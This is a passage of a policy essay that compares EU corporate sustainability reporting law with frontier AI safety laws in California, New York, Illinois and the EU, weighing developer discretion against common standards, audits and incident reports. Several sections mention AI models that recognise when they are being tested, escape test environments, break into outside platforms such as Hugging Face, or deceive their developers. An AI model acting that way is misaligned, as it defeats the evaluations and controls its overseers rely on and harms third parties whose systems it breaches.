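The second premise has a different problem, because the theory behind it can explain almost any outcome. If a company cites a standard and ignores it, the theory's explanation is decoupling. If the company cites nothing, the explanation is that the law was too vague to demand more, and if it applies the standard in full, the explanation is that outsiders must have been able to inspect its work. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) extends the theory further by arguing that as companies add layers of AI oversight, such as legal, ethics and audit teams, authority spreads across them and actual control can weaken. On this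 view, strict rules can fail as well as loose ones, so the failure of a loose rule is weak evidence that its looseness was to blame.

The theory is more useful if its supporters specify in advance when decoupling should occur. Meyer and Rowan's account implies that companies will report with more substance where outsiders can check the result. The Spanish results fit this, since companies there did much better than others at reporting the gender pay gap, a number that readers can compare, but hardly better on the detail of their policies. But Spanish law also required the pay figure, so compliance with the law would explain the result equally well. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective, which Edelman's theory leaves open.

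Defenders of free choice can reply to the third premise that substantive reporting improves a company's reputation. The European Commission accepts that some companies publish information voluntarily because it helps their reputation or their access to capital. Investor demand had also grown very quickly. The Commission quotes an OECD estimate that investments following some environmental, social or governance practice exceeded $17 trillion in Europe.

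But more demand is not enough by itself. If the reputation in the Birch example were worth €1 million instead of €500,000, citing the Guiding Principles without applying them would still earn €220,000 more than applying them, because Birch gets the reputation either way. Reputation gives companies a reason to apply the principles, rather than just cite them, only if readers can detect empty citations often enough or will pay extra for proof that a company has applied them.

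Detection may be easier for AI in one respect, because one researcher could read every published safety policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published such policies for advanced AI by December 2025, whereas the directive produced thousands of reports, too many for one person to read. But reading a policy doesn't show whether staff follow it. The same paper cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that pausing development is so expensive that developers have strong incentives to comply only superficially.

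## The case for letting companies choose

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of advanced AI begin with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and let developers work out how to meet them. Regulators would add more specific rules as they gain expertise and safety methods improve. Schuett recommends this approach even though he sees strong incentives for superficial compliance.

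A defender of free choice can therefore accept that many companies will do little with it at first, but argue that a standard fixed too early would do worse, and that companies' own documents have uses regardless of which outside standard they cite.

### A light law first

Howitt, the European Parliament's negotiator, defends the directive in his foreword to the study by the Alliance for Corporate Transparency. He describes the first law as deliberately "light touch" and open to a wide range of frameworks, which he considers reasonable because most large European businesses were new to this kind of reporting. By 2020 there was evidence of how companies had used this freedom, and he wanted lawmakers to strengthen the directive without going "fully to the other extreme". Among other things, he proposed making companies set targets and report on their progress every year.

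The flexibility also had a political purpose. Howitt wrote in 2021 that it helped to introduce companies to reporting and "to win their support". The original negotiations had been deeply polarised, but 81% of companies in the European Commission's later consultation backed standardisation. A strict law might never have passed in 2014, and experience of reporting may have persuaded companies that a common standard would make their work easier.

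In Howitt's account, lawmakers learn from the first law what to require next, whether or not companies learn anything from it. The Alliance's two rounds of research showed little improvement, and Howitt warned that simply giving companies more time might make their reports worse.

Howitt had a stake in the question, as he acknowledged in Board Agenda's *Companies should embrace Europe’s roadmap to stakeholder capitalism* (2020). By then he was also a senior associate at Frank Bold, which coordinated the Alliance. He may not have planned the later tightening from the start. In *The role of corporate reporting*, a speech he gave as a member of the European Parliament, he told companies not to wait for the Commission's non-binding guidance. He doubted that governments needed to offer incentives, because reporting was now part of company law and most companies appreciated good corporate governance.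 The Alliance's results did not support that optimism.

### Does tightening follow?

In Europe it did, but slowly. The EU adopted the directive ten years before its stricter successor began, and has since scaled the successor back. In July 2026 the Commission cut the mandatory data points in the new standards by more than 60%, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Simplified EU sustainability reporting standards for non-EU companies*.

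California has moved much faster. In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state published recommendations for a stricter regime. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state itself should set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement them, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

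This sequence looks like the one Howitt describes, but the cause seems different. The governor's announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which started the process in September, also mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. Some of this information may have reached the state through SB 53's incident reports. Even so, the governor seems to have responded more to alarm about the incidents than to anything developers wrote in their safety frameworks.

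California also had a stricter design available before it chose the lighter SB 53. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The September order revived parts of that bill, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). SB 53 may therefore have delayed stricter rules by two years instead of preparing the way for them. A defender would reply that the stricter bill failed and SB 53 passed, so the real alternative was no law.

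A first law may also be light because of lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. An industry with that much influence may also be able to block a second law.

Tobacco regulation in the United States followed this path. The first federal rule, in 1966, required cigarette packets to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for this wording over something stronger, and the federal rule then overrode tougher efforts by states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes this case, though it is otherwise one of the main sources for the view that AI law should begin with disclosure.

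### Rules for methods that are still changing

Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and a working group of academics and policy researchers published the final version in June 2025. It discusses the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for firm evidence may be unprepared for a sudden advance in AI.

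The dilemma is most serious for testing. Bommasani and colleagues describe the methods for evaluating AI models as ad hoc and at an early stage. Exams written for humans may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice, and there were no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities. Newer models could often detect that they were being tested, so the results might understate the danger. A law that set a pass mark on one of these tests could have given the public false confidence for years.

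Schuett and colleagues give a similar example from safety training. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. By 2024, research suggested that changing the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older technique would have given developers less reason to look for a better one. Schuett and colleagues also advise against making voluntary standards too specific too soon, because they carry the same risk.

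The California report recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know most about their own systems, so the state should rely on their expertise but make them publish information that others can check. The report calls for public disclosure, whistleblower protection, access for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm. These measures would reduce risk somewhat and also produce evidence for later rules.

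*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the US think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies this reasoning to SB 53. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The report says that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and treats California's experience as useful evidence for other governments. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

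On this view, the law is meant to help regulators learn which tests work, and counting citations doesn't measure that. A developer that cites no outside standard still helps if it describes its tests in enough detail for regulators to learn from them.

Whether disclosure is worth the delay depends on how quickly the state learns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound testing standard prevents $10 million of harm a year and a poor one prevents none. Any standard the state adopts stays in force until the end of a five-year period.

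| What the state does | Chance that the standard is sound | Years in force | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a standard now | 40% | 5 | $20 million |
| Collects disclosures for two years, then fixes one | 80% | 3 | $24 million |
| Collects disclosures for three years, then fixes one | 80% | 2 | $16 million |
| Waits two years and learns nothing | 40% | 3 | $12 million |

With these figures, waiting is better only if it lasts less than two and a half years and the state learns a good deal from the disclosures. In Europe, about six years passed between the first reports under the directive and the start of its successor. Delay is also worse if the harm is severe or irreversible, which the table does not account for.

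The case for postponing a standard also assumes that a poor one would stay in force. A government that can easily update a standard has less reason to wait. The history in the California report includes evidence for and against this assumption. Engineers designed the early internet for a small, trusted community of users, and weaknesses in the design persisted long after a computer worm compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day in 1988. But building codes are highly prescriptive, down to the height of a stair, and authorities keep revising them as engineering improves.

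Giving developers discretion early can also make it hard to remove later. If other states copy a law that leaves the content of safety frameworks to developers, companies will build their compliance systems around it and may resist any change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* already reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The authorities that copied SB 53 may not all adopt the stricter rules its defenders expect to come later.

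### Who checks the evidence

Schuett and colleagues make their advice conditional on regulators and independent third parties overseeing compliance closely from the beginning, because they assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before releasing it. Regulators might also work permanently in developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues accept that stricter rules might be better if their assumptions prove wrong.

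The directive gave companies the freedom without this oversight, since it required auditors only to check that a statement existed. A lawmaker who cites the theory to defend the directive is therefore relying on its case for freedom and leaving out its condition of oversight.

In one of the California report's case studies, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. If a law had required the company to disclose only its views on climate risk, the disclosure could have misled lawmakers. The report concludes that transparency alone is not enough and that independent assessors must verify companies' claims.

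California has powers to check developers' claims but no routine process for doing so. Of two recent laws, SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses notes that neither requires developers to be audited. The federal government may act sooner. A White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

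The researchers who make the case for disclosure also have ties to AI companies and state government. The Carnegie report discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, now works at Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, now works at OpenAI. Both companies publish safety frameworks under SB 53. Another writer, Michael Chen, has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which the state consulted on its November recommendations. All three finished their work on the report before they moved.

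These moves do not show that anyone shaped the conclusions to suit a future employer, and companies have little reason to welcome a report that calls for verification of their claims. The overlap between the reports is a bigger reason for caution. Cuéllar co-led the California report, and Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. According to the executive order, SB 53 built on the first report's recommendations, so the second report partly assesses a law that its own writers helped to inspire. The two reports are best treated as one developed argument, so their agreement adds little independent support.

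### Holding companies to their own words

A company that writes its own rules can be held to them. Suppose one AI developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that exceeds a stated score. Another says only that it follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. If a whistleblower shows that the first developer skipped the test, it has clearly broken its promise, whereas the second could argue for years about what the framework required.

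The directive required companies to describe their policies, but SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. A developer's own precise commitment can therefore bind it more tightly than a broad outside standard, and the developer can fit that commitment to its technology without waiting for a committee to agree on a standard. This may be the best reason to care less about whether developers cite outside standards.

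But precise promises are also the easiest to break. If a developer names a test, a score and a deadline, the attorney general can prove a violation by showing that it missed any one of them. It would be almost impossible to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. If the law penalises broken promises but sets no minimum for their content, the most candid developer will run the greatest legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will advise vagueness.

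European reports contain plenty of such language. Howitt quotes a large mining or energy company whose objective was that the wellbeing of people and the environment "is considered in everything that we do". Nobody could show that the company had failed to meet this objective. Such wording was merely unhelpful under the directive, but it also protects the company where a law enforces the company's own words.

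A developer can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. However, SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so much of this happened before the law enforced such promises. The record shows that voluntary commitments are weak, but not how much stronger they will be when the law enforces them.

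Howitt's proposal on targets suggests a partial remedy. A law could let each company choose its target but require that the target be measurable and that the company report its progress each year. A similar law for AI would let developers choose their tests but require them to name the tests and say which results would stop a release. The Alliance found that companies with targets were more likely to have audits, although this may only mean that diligent companies do both.

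### Learning from variety

Free choice produces a variety of approaches that outsiders can learn from. If every developer followed the same standard, nobody could see whether another approach worked better. Companies have often found a better method before governments required it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and nine years later the US government required seat belts in all new cars. The California report cites this case but adds that society has only a fraction of that time to settle its rules for AI.

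Researchers can also use published documents to compare companies and show where the weakest ones fall short. The California report uses the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing the measures taken against them, so policymakers could see where to ask for more. The Alliance's published results allowed similar comparisons in Europe, although the Alliance chose not to rank companies.

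But comparison under the directive did not lead most companies to copy the best reports. *Lessons Learned* (Gregor, 2025) describes Frank Bold's 2024 research on the last reports before the CSRD took effect. After seven years of reporting, only 15% of companies explained their specific material impacts, even briefly. The other 85% listed generic topics without connecting them to the business, or did not say which matters were material. Gregor heads the responsible companies section at Frank Bold and favours common standards, but the figures suggest that companies were not steadily learning from published examples.

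Companies agreed more on greenhouse gases. About half reported their Scope 3 emissions (those from suppliers, customers and the rest of the value chain) in line with the GHG Protocol, a widely used accounting method. This suggests that companies can converge on a voluntary standard when one method dominates. But another 33% published Scope 3 figures that left out categories likely to be significant for them. In a simple ranking, these companies would look cleaner than similar competitors that counted everything. An AI developer that tests its models lightly could gain the same advantage, because it would have fewer dangerous results to publish.

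## Whether AI laws leave the same freedom as the directive

The new AI laws give developers about as much freedom to choose outside standards as the directive gave companies to choose frameworks, but much less freedom to ignore their own documents. A company that accurately reported a policy it had failed to carry out had complied with the directive, while a developer that did the same could face a penalty under SB 53.

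### Two meanings of "framework"

In the directive, a framework is an outside text, such as GRI or the UN Guiding Principles, that a company may use to prepare its report, whereas in SB 53 it is the developer's own document. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, defines a "frontier AI framework" as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". New York and Illinois use the same definition, and the EU's Code of Practice calls its equivalent a "Safety and Security Framework".

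SB 53's closest equivalent to the directive's named guidelines is the phrase "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a well-known American example, has a confusing name because it is an outside standard despite being called a framework.

Whether an AI developer follows the outside standards it cites is therefore a separate question from whether it follows its own documents. Suppose a developer cites NIST in its safety framework and promises there to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer might run every test on time but ignore NIST's recommendation to consult the people its systems could harm. It would have kept its own promise but applied NIST only in part. Another developer might hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing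 AI, and still release a model before finishing the tests in its own framework.

The two questions overlap if a developer commits to following an outside standard. If its document says it applies the NIST framework to every model, departing from the framework also breaks the developer's own commitment. If the document says only that NIST "informed" its approach, the developer has promised almost nothing. SB 53 does not prescribe the wording, so developers decide how far a citation binds them.

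### The laws and their dates

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendment replaced the main provisions with text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

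Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers must register with the state from January 2027, but they do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 2028.

The EU's Code of Practice has a different legal status because it is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that it is adequate for that purpose. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Enforcement for models already on the market begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of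 AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that those delays concern high-risk AI systems, such as ones built into regulated products.

The state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override the burdensome ones, according to CSIS. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

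The table compares the main provisions. The figures for computing power are the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| | Directive | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Reports published in 2018 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | EU enforcement from August 2026 |
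| Who is covered | Large public-interest companies with over 500 employees | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, generally above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | Yearly statement on four matters | Safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus the auditor's report | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where risk makes this necessary |
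| Outside standards | May rely on one, and must then name it | Describe how they "approach" incorporating them | Describe "in detail" how they "handle" incorporating them | As in California | May rely on international standards; must at least match the state of the art |
| Duty to follow their own document | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks | Auditor confirms that the statement exists | No routine check; attorney general can sue | State office oversees the law; attorney general can sue | Independent auditor every year; attorney general can sue | EU AI Office |
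| Maximum penalty | Set by each member state | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

### What the laws require on outside standards

SB 53 lists ten matters that a large developer's safety framework must cover, the first of which is the use of outside standards. This gives developers slightly less freedom than the directive did. A European company could leave frameworks out of its report without comment, but a developer that left out standards would probably violate the law by publishing an incomplete document.

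But a single sentence saying that no outside standard suits the developer's models could be enough. SB 53 also gives no examples of acceptable standards, so in that respect developers have less guidance than companies had from recital 9 of the directive.

The law makes reporting mandatory, but it standardises only the list of topics, not what developers write under each one. This fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

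The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses somewhat stricter wording, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten matters. A one-line answer would probably not meet that requirement, but a developer could still explain at length why it uses no outside standard. The law's rule-making power may matter more, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. New York could therefore narrow developers' freedom without passing another law.

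Illinois returned to California's verb, "approaches", in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315.

In Europe, the main choice is whether to sign the Code. Developers that don't sign can show compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

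A developer that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) accepts a detailed standard with ten commitments on safety and security. The code mentions other standards mainly as support. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover the same ground, and they must tell the AI Office how far their model security measures align with relevant standards or guidance. This reporting duty resembles the Commission's advice under the directive that companies should match each framework to specific disclosures, but signatories have committed to doing it.

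### Where choosing a standard makes it binding

For incident reports, by contrast, SB 53 lets a developer follow an outside text in place of the state's rules only if California's Office of Emergency Services has designated it. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated text violates SB 53 if it fails to do so.

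The directive did not make a framework binding on a company that named it. California lawmakers did make a chosen standard binding, but only for incident reports, where the rules are concrete enough to enforce. A 15-day deadline, for example, is much easier to enforce than "industry-consensus best practices".

Illinois applies this mechanism more broadly. A developer can satisfy all of SB 315 by following a designated federal text, provided that the text also requires independent audits. Another Illinois bill proposed naming a standard directly. It would treat a developer with a similar safety protocol as compliant with one of the bill's duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. Under such a law, a regulator would at least know which text to compare with the developer's conduct.

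### How far developers must follow their own documents

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks and bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It similarly bans all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

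These rules could make some ceremonial citations unlawful. If Birch, the invented clothing company that cited a guideline without applying it, were a large AI developer, the attorney general could argue that its citation misled the public about its safety work. Birch might reply that its managers honestly believed the staff were applying the standard. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, organisations usually keep up appearances through this kind of sincere belief, so the good-faith exemption could protect many such developers. They would still have to show that the belief was reasonable.

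The duty to comply is also only as demanding as the document. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not require those thresholds to be measurable or forbid the release of a model that exceeds one. The Code is much more specific. For each major risk, a signatory generally has to:

- define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached;
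- describe the safeguards it would need at each level;
- estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far;
- go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The signatory keeps some freedom because it still decides what counts as acceptable. But it must justify its decision to the AI Office with evidence, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must also assess whether it has followed its framework and record any departures and the reasons for them.

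The public may see less in Europe than in California. Signatories give the AI Office their complete safety framework but publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. In California, developers publish the framework but may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The directive's exemption was narrower. AI developers have better reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. But readers may need the details they remove to judge a test.

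### Who checks, and what they check against

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents but may require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report, redacted if necessary, within 30 days of receiving it.

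The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audit as a check on whether companies comply with their own standards. The auditor would therefore examine the use of an outside standard mainly where the developer had promised to apply it. A developer with ambitious promises might fail an audit that one with modest promises could pass.

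California's legislature added a requirement for outside evaluators while writing SB 53, then removed it, CSIS reports. New York removed a similar audit requirement from the RAISE Act during negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center. Developers in both states need only disclose how they use outside evaluators.

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

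### What the NIST and ISO standards cover

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are the two outside standards that developers of all kinds can most readily cite. Both deal mainly with how an organisation manages risk, and neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published its framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and covers AI of every kind, from hiring software to chatbots. It groups its recommendations under four functions:

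- **Govern:** assign responsibility for risk and set policies.
- **Map:** work out where and how people will use a system, and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and prepare for failures.

Under each function, NIST describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the organisation. For example, it recommends that an organisation determine how much risk it will tolerate, but does not set the amount. The framework briefly mentions catastrophic risk, advising organisations to safely stop development and deployment where such risks are present until they can manage them. It gives no test for deciding when they can.

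NIST's July 2024 supplement on generative AI comes closer to the subject of SB 53. Its twelve risk categories include information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it also covers the use of AI in cyberattacks. It has no separate category for a model that escapes its developer's control, which is one of the three kinds of catastrophe in SB 53.

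The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies a management system for AI, in December 2023. An organisation sets a policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, and selects controls from an annex or explains why it left them out. It then audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside body can certify the management system.

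The certificate covers the management system and does not establish that a particular model is safe. A bank with a customer service chatbot and a developer of the most advanced models could both hold one. The standard leaves each organisation to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified developers could set very different limits on how much help their models may give with a biological weapon.

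The NIST framework most resembles ISO 26000 among the guidelines the directive names, since ISO 26000 offers guidance without certification. ISO/IEC 42001 most resembles EMAS, which combines a management system with an outside check. A developer could apply either AI standard in full and still have to invent the central part of its safety framework, which is the thresholds and tests for catastrophic capabilities. A developer's failure to cite these standards is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a European company's failure to cite GRI, which offered ready-made disclosures on the subjects the company had to report on. Developers have less excuse for ignoring the standards' advice on assigning responsibility and recording decisions, because it also applies to catastrophic risks.

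"Industry-consensus best practices" might fill the gap on thresholds and tests, but they are hardly an outside standard in such a small industry. The Code defines best practice as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as best. If five leading developers all adopt a weak test, it may become the best practice that each of them can cite, which would repeat the pattern Edelman found in employment law.

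### A handful of developers

SB 53 covers far fewer companies than the directive did. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above California's computing threshold in estimates by the research group Epoch AI, all from OpenAI and xAI. That count is probably too low for late 2026, because it depends on outsiders' estimates of computing power and leaves out newer models. About fifteen more models were between the EU's threshold and California's.

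A developer that omits a common safeguard will stand out in such a small group, but percentages mean little. If a law covers eight developers and one stops citing NIST, perhaps because one employee rewrote the document, the citation rate falls by 12.5 percentage points.

The developers also have more influence over the rules than most companies had over the directive. CSIS finds that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to discussions across the regimes it compared, and that some of the same researchers advised both European and American lawmakers. It describes the similar laws as the product of "coevolution" between governments and companies. Their similarity is therefore not independent evidence that their balance between freedom and control is right.

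### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The AI laws give governments two sources of information that the directive did not provide. Developers must report serious incidents, and most of the laws protect employees who report wrongdoing. Either source could reveal that a developer's conduct differs from what its document describes.

California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three set a limit of 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories to the Code have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

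The definitions may matter more than the deadlines. California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but most of the other cases it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report the break-in under that definition. The Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory would probably have to report the same event to the AI Office within five days.

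Regulators may also learn of incidents from the press first. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the new powers, reports that Brando Benifei, who handled the AI Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the incident in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began.

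The public will learn much less from these reports than regulators will. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California. Readers will therefore often be unable to compare a developer's safety framework with its record.

Whistleblowers can compare a developer's published promises with its daily work because they see both. In California, staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law, including by departing from its own safety framework. The developer may not retaliate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation.

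This protection covers only some employees. An engineer who notices a skipped test but has no responsibility for safety incidents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar rules, and New York removed its own from the RAISE Act before the bill became law. In the EU, the Code refers to existing whistleblower law, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, as Gao reports.

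Companies under the directive reported mostly on things that happen every year, such as emissions and workplace accidents, so readers could sometimes compare a policy with its results. SB 53 concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even a developer with poor safeguards might go for years without one, so a year without an incident is weak evidence that a developer follows its safety framework or that the framework is any good.

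## Whether naming a framework or having to report changed conduct

Emissions, spills and lawsuits recur every year, so researchers can often compare what large companies report with what they do. Research on whether companies follow the frameworks they adopt is mostly discouraging. Research on whether companies behaved differently once the directive made them report, whichever framework they named, is somewhat more encouraging. However, it is hard to separate the law's effect from other changes in the same years.

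### Top-rated reports and the news

GRI's principles require a balanced account, so a company that fully applies GRI has to report its failures as well as its successes. Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, compared the sustainability reports of eleven energy companies and twelve mining companies for 2007 with press coverage of those companies. All the reports had one of GRI's two highest ratings, A or A+, which required them to address all 79 of GRI's core indicators and follow its principles. Outside auditors had verified most of the reports.

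Five researchers searched newspapers, journals, government documents and campaign groups' websites for harmful events involving these companies. They kept an event only if it happened in 2007, clearly concerned an issue in GRI's indicators and appeared in at least two independent sources. This left 116 events, which Boiral then looked for in the companies' reports.

The reports clearly described only 10% of the events, or about 12 of the 116. They left out 54% altogether. They mentioned the remaining 36% so vaguely or incompletely that a reader would struggle to recognise the problem. (The study's abstract gives 90% as the share of events that companies did not report, which combines these last two groups.)

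BP, for example, reported the $12 million fine it had paid over its operations in Alaska. The European Commission was investigating whether the German energy company RWE had illegally kept competitors out of a regional gas market, but in its report RWE mentioned only a demand that independent companies run its networks. People living near the Red Dog Mine in Alaska announced that they would sue its operator, Teck Cominco, over more than 770 violations of environmental rules. The company did not explicitly mention the violations in its report and described the mine's recorded releases as "not pollution in the conventional sense".

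A top rating was therefore poor evidence that a company had applied GRI in full. The rating depended largely on how many indicators a report addressed, and a company can address an indicator on discrimination by describing its policy without mentioning that its own staff had sued over discrimination. Boiral found that Shell had omitted such lawsuits involving hundreds of employees.

However, the study has no comparison group. Companies that did not use GRI might have left out even more, so the results do not show that GRI is useless. Boiral also chose two industries with frequent conflicts, and some of the events were allegations that a court could later have rejected. Boiral responds that GRI expected companies to address their stakeholders' concerns even when they thought the criticism unfair.

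*GHG Reporting and Impression Management* (2018) found a similar problem in climate reporting by 21 energy companies with the same top ratings over five years. It identifies significant departures from GRI's standards in 86 of the 93 reports (92%) that outside auditors had checked, so an auditor's approval evidently did not guarantee that a report met the standard it cited. Six of the companies' disclosures also became increasingly opaque over the period.

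These companies published long reports with a great deal of data, so they were not citing GRI in name only. They resemble companies that apply part of a framework and leave out the most embarrassing material. Both studies compare reports with what the companies should have disclosed, so they cannot show whether using GRI made a company pollute less or treat its workers better.

### Members of the UN Global Compact

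Companies that join the UN Global Compact promise to act on its ten principles, so researchers can look for changes in conduct as well as in reports. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. The Compact does not verify members' yearly progress reports, and it expels members only if they repeatedly fail to submit one. Its founders expected companies to improve by learning from each other. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said in 2010 that the Compact had deliberately made joining easy so that companies with serious problems could take part.

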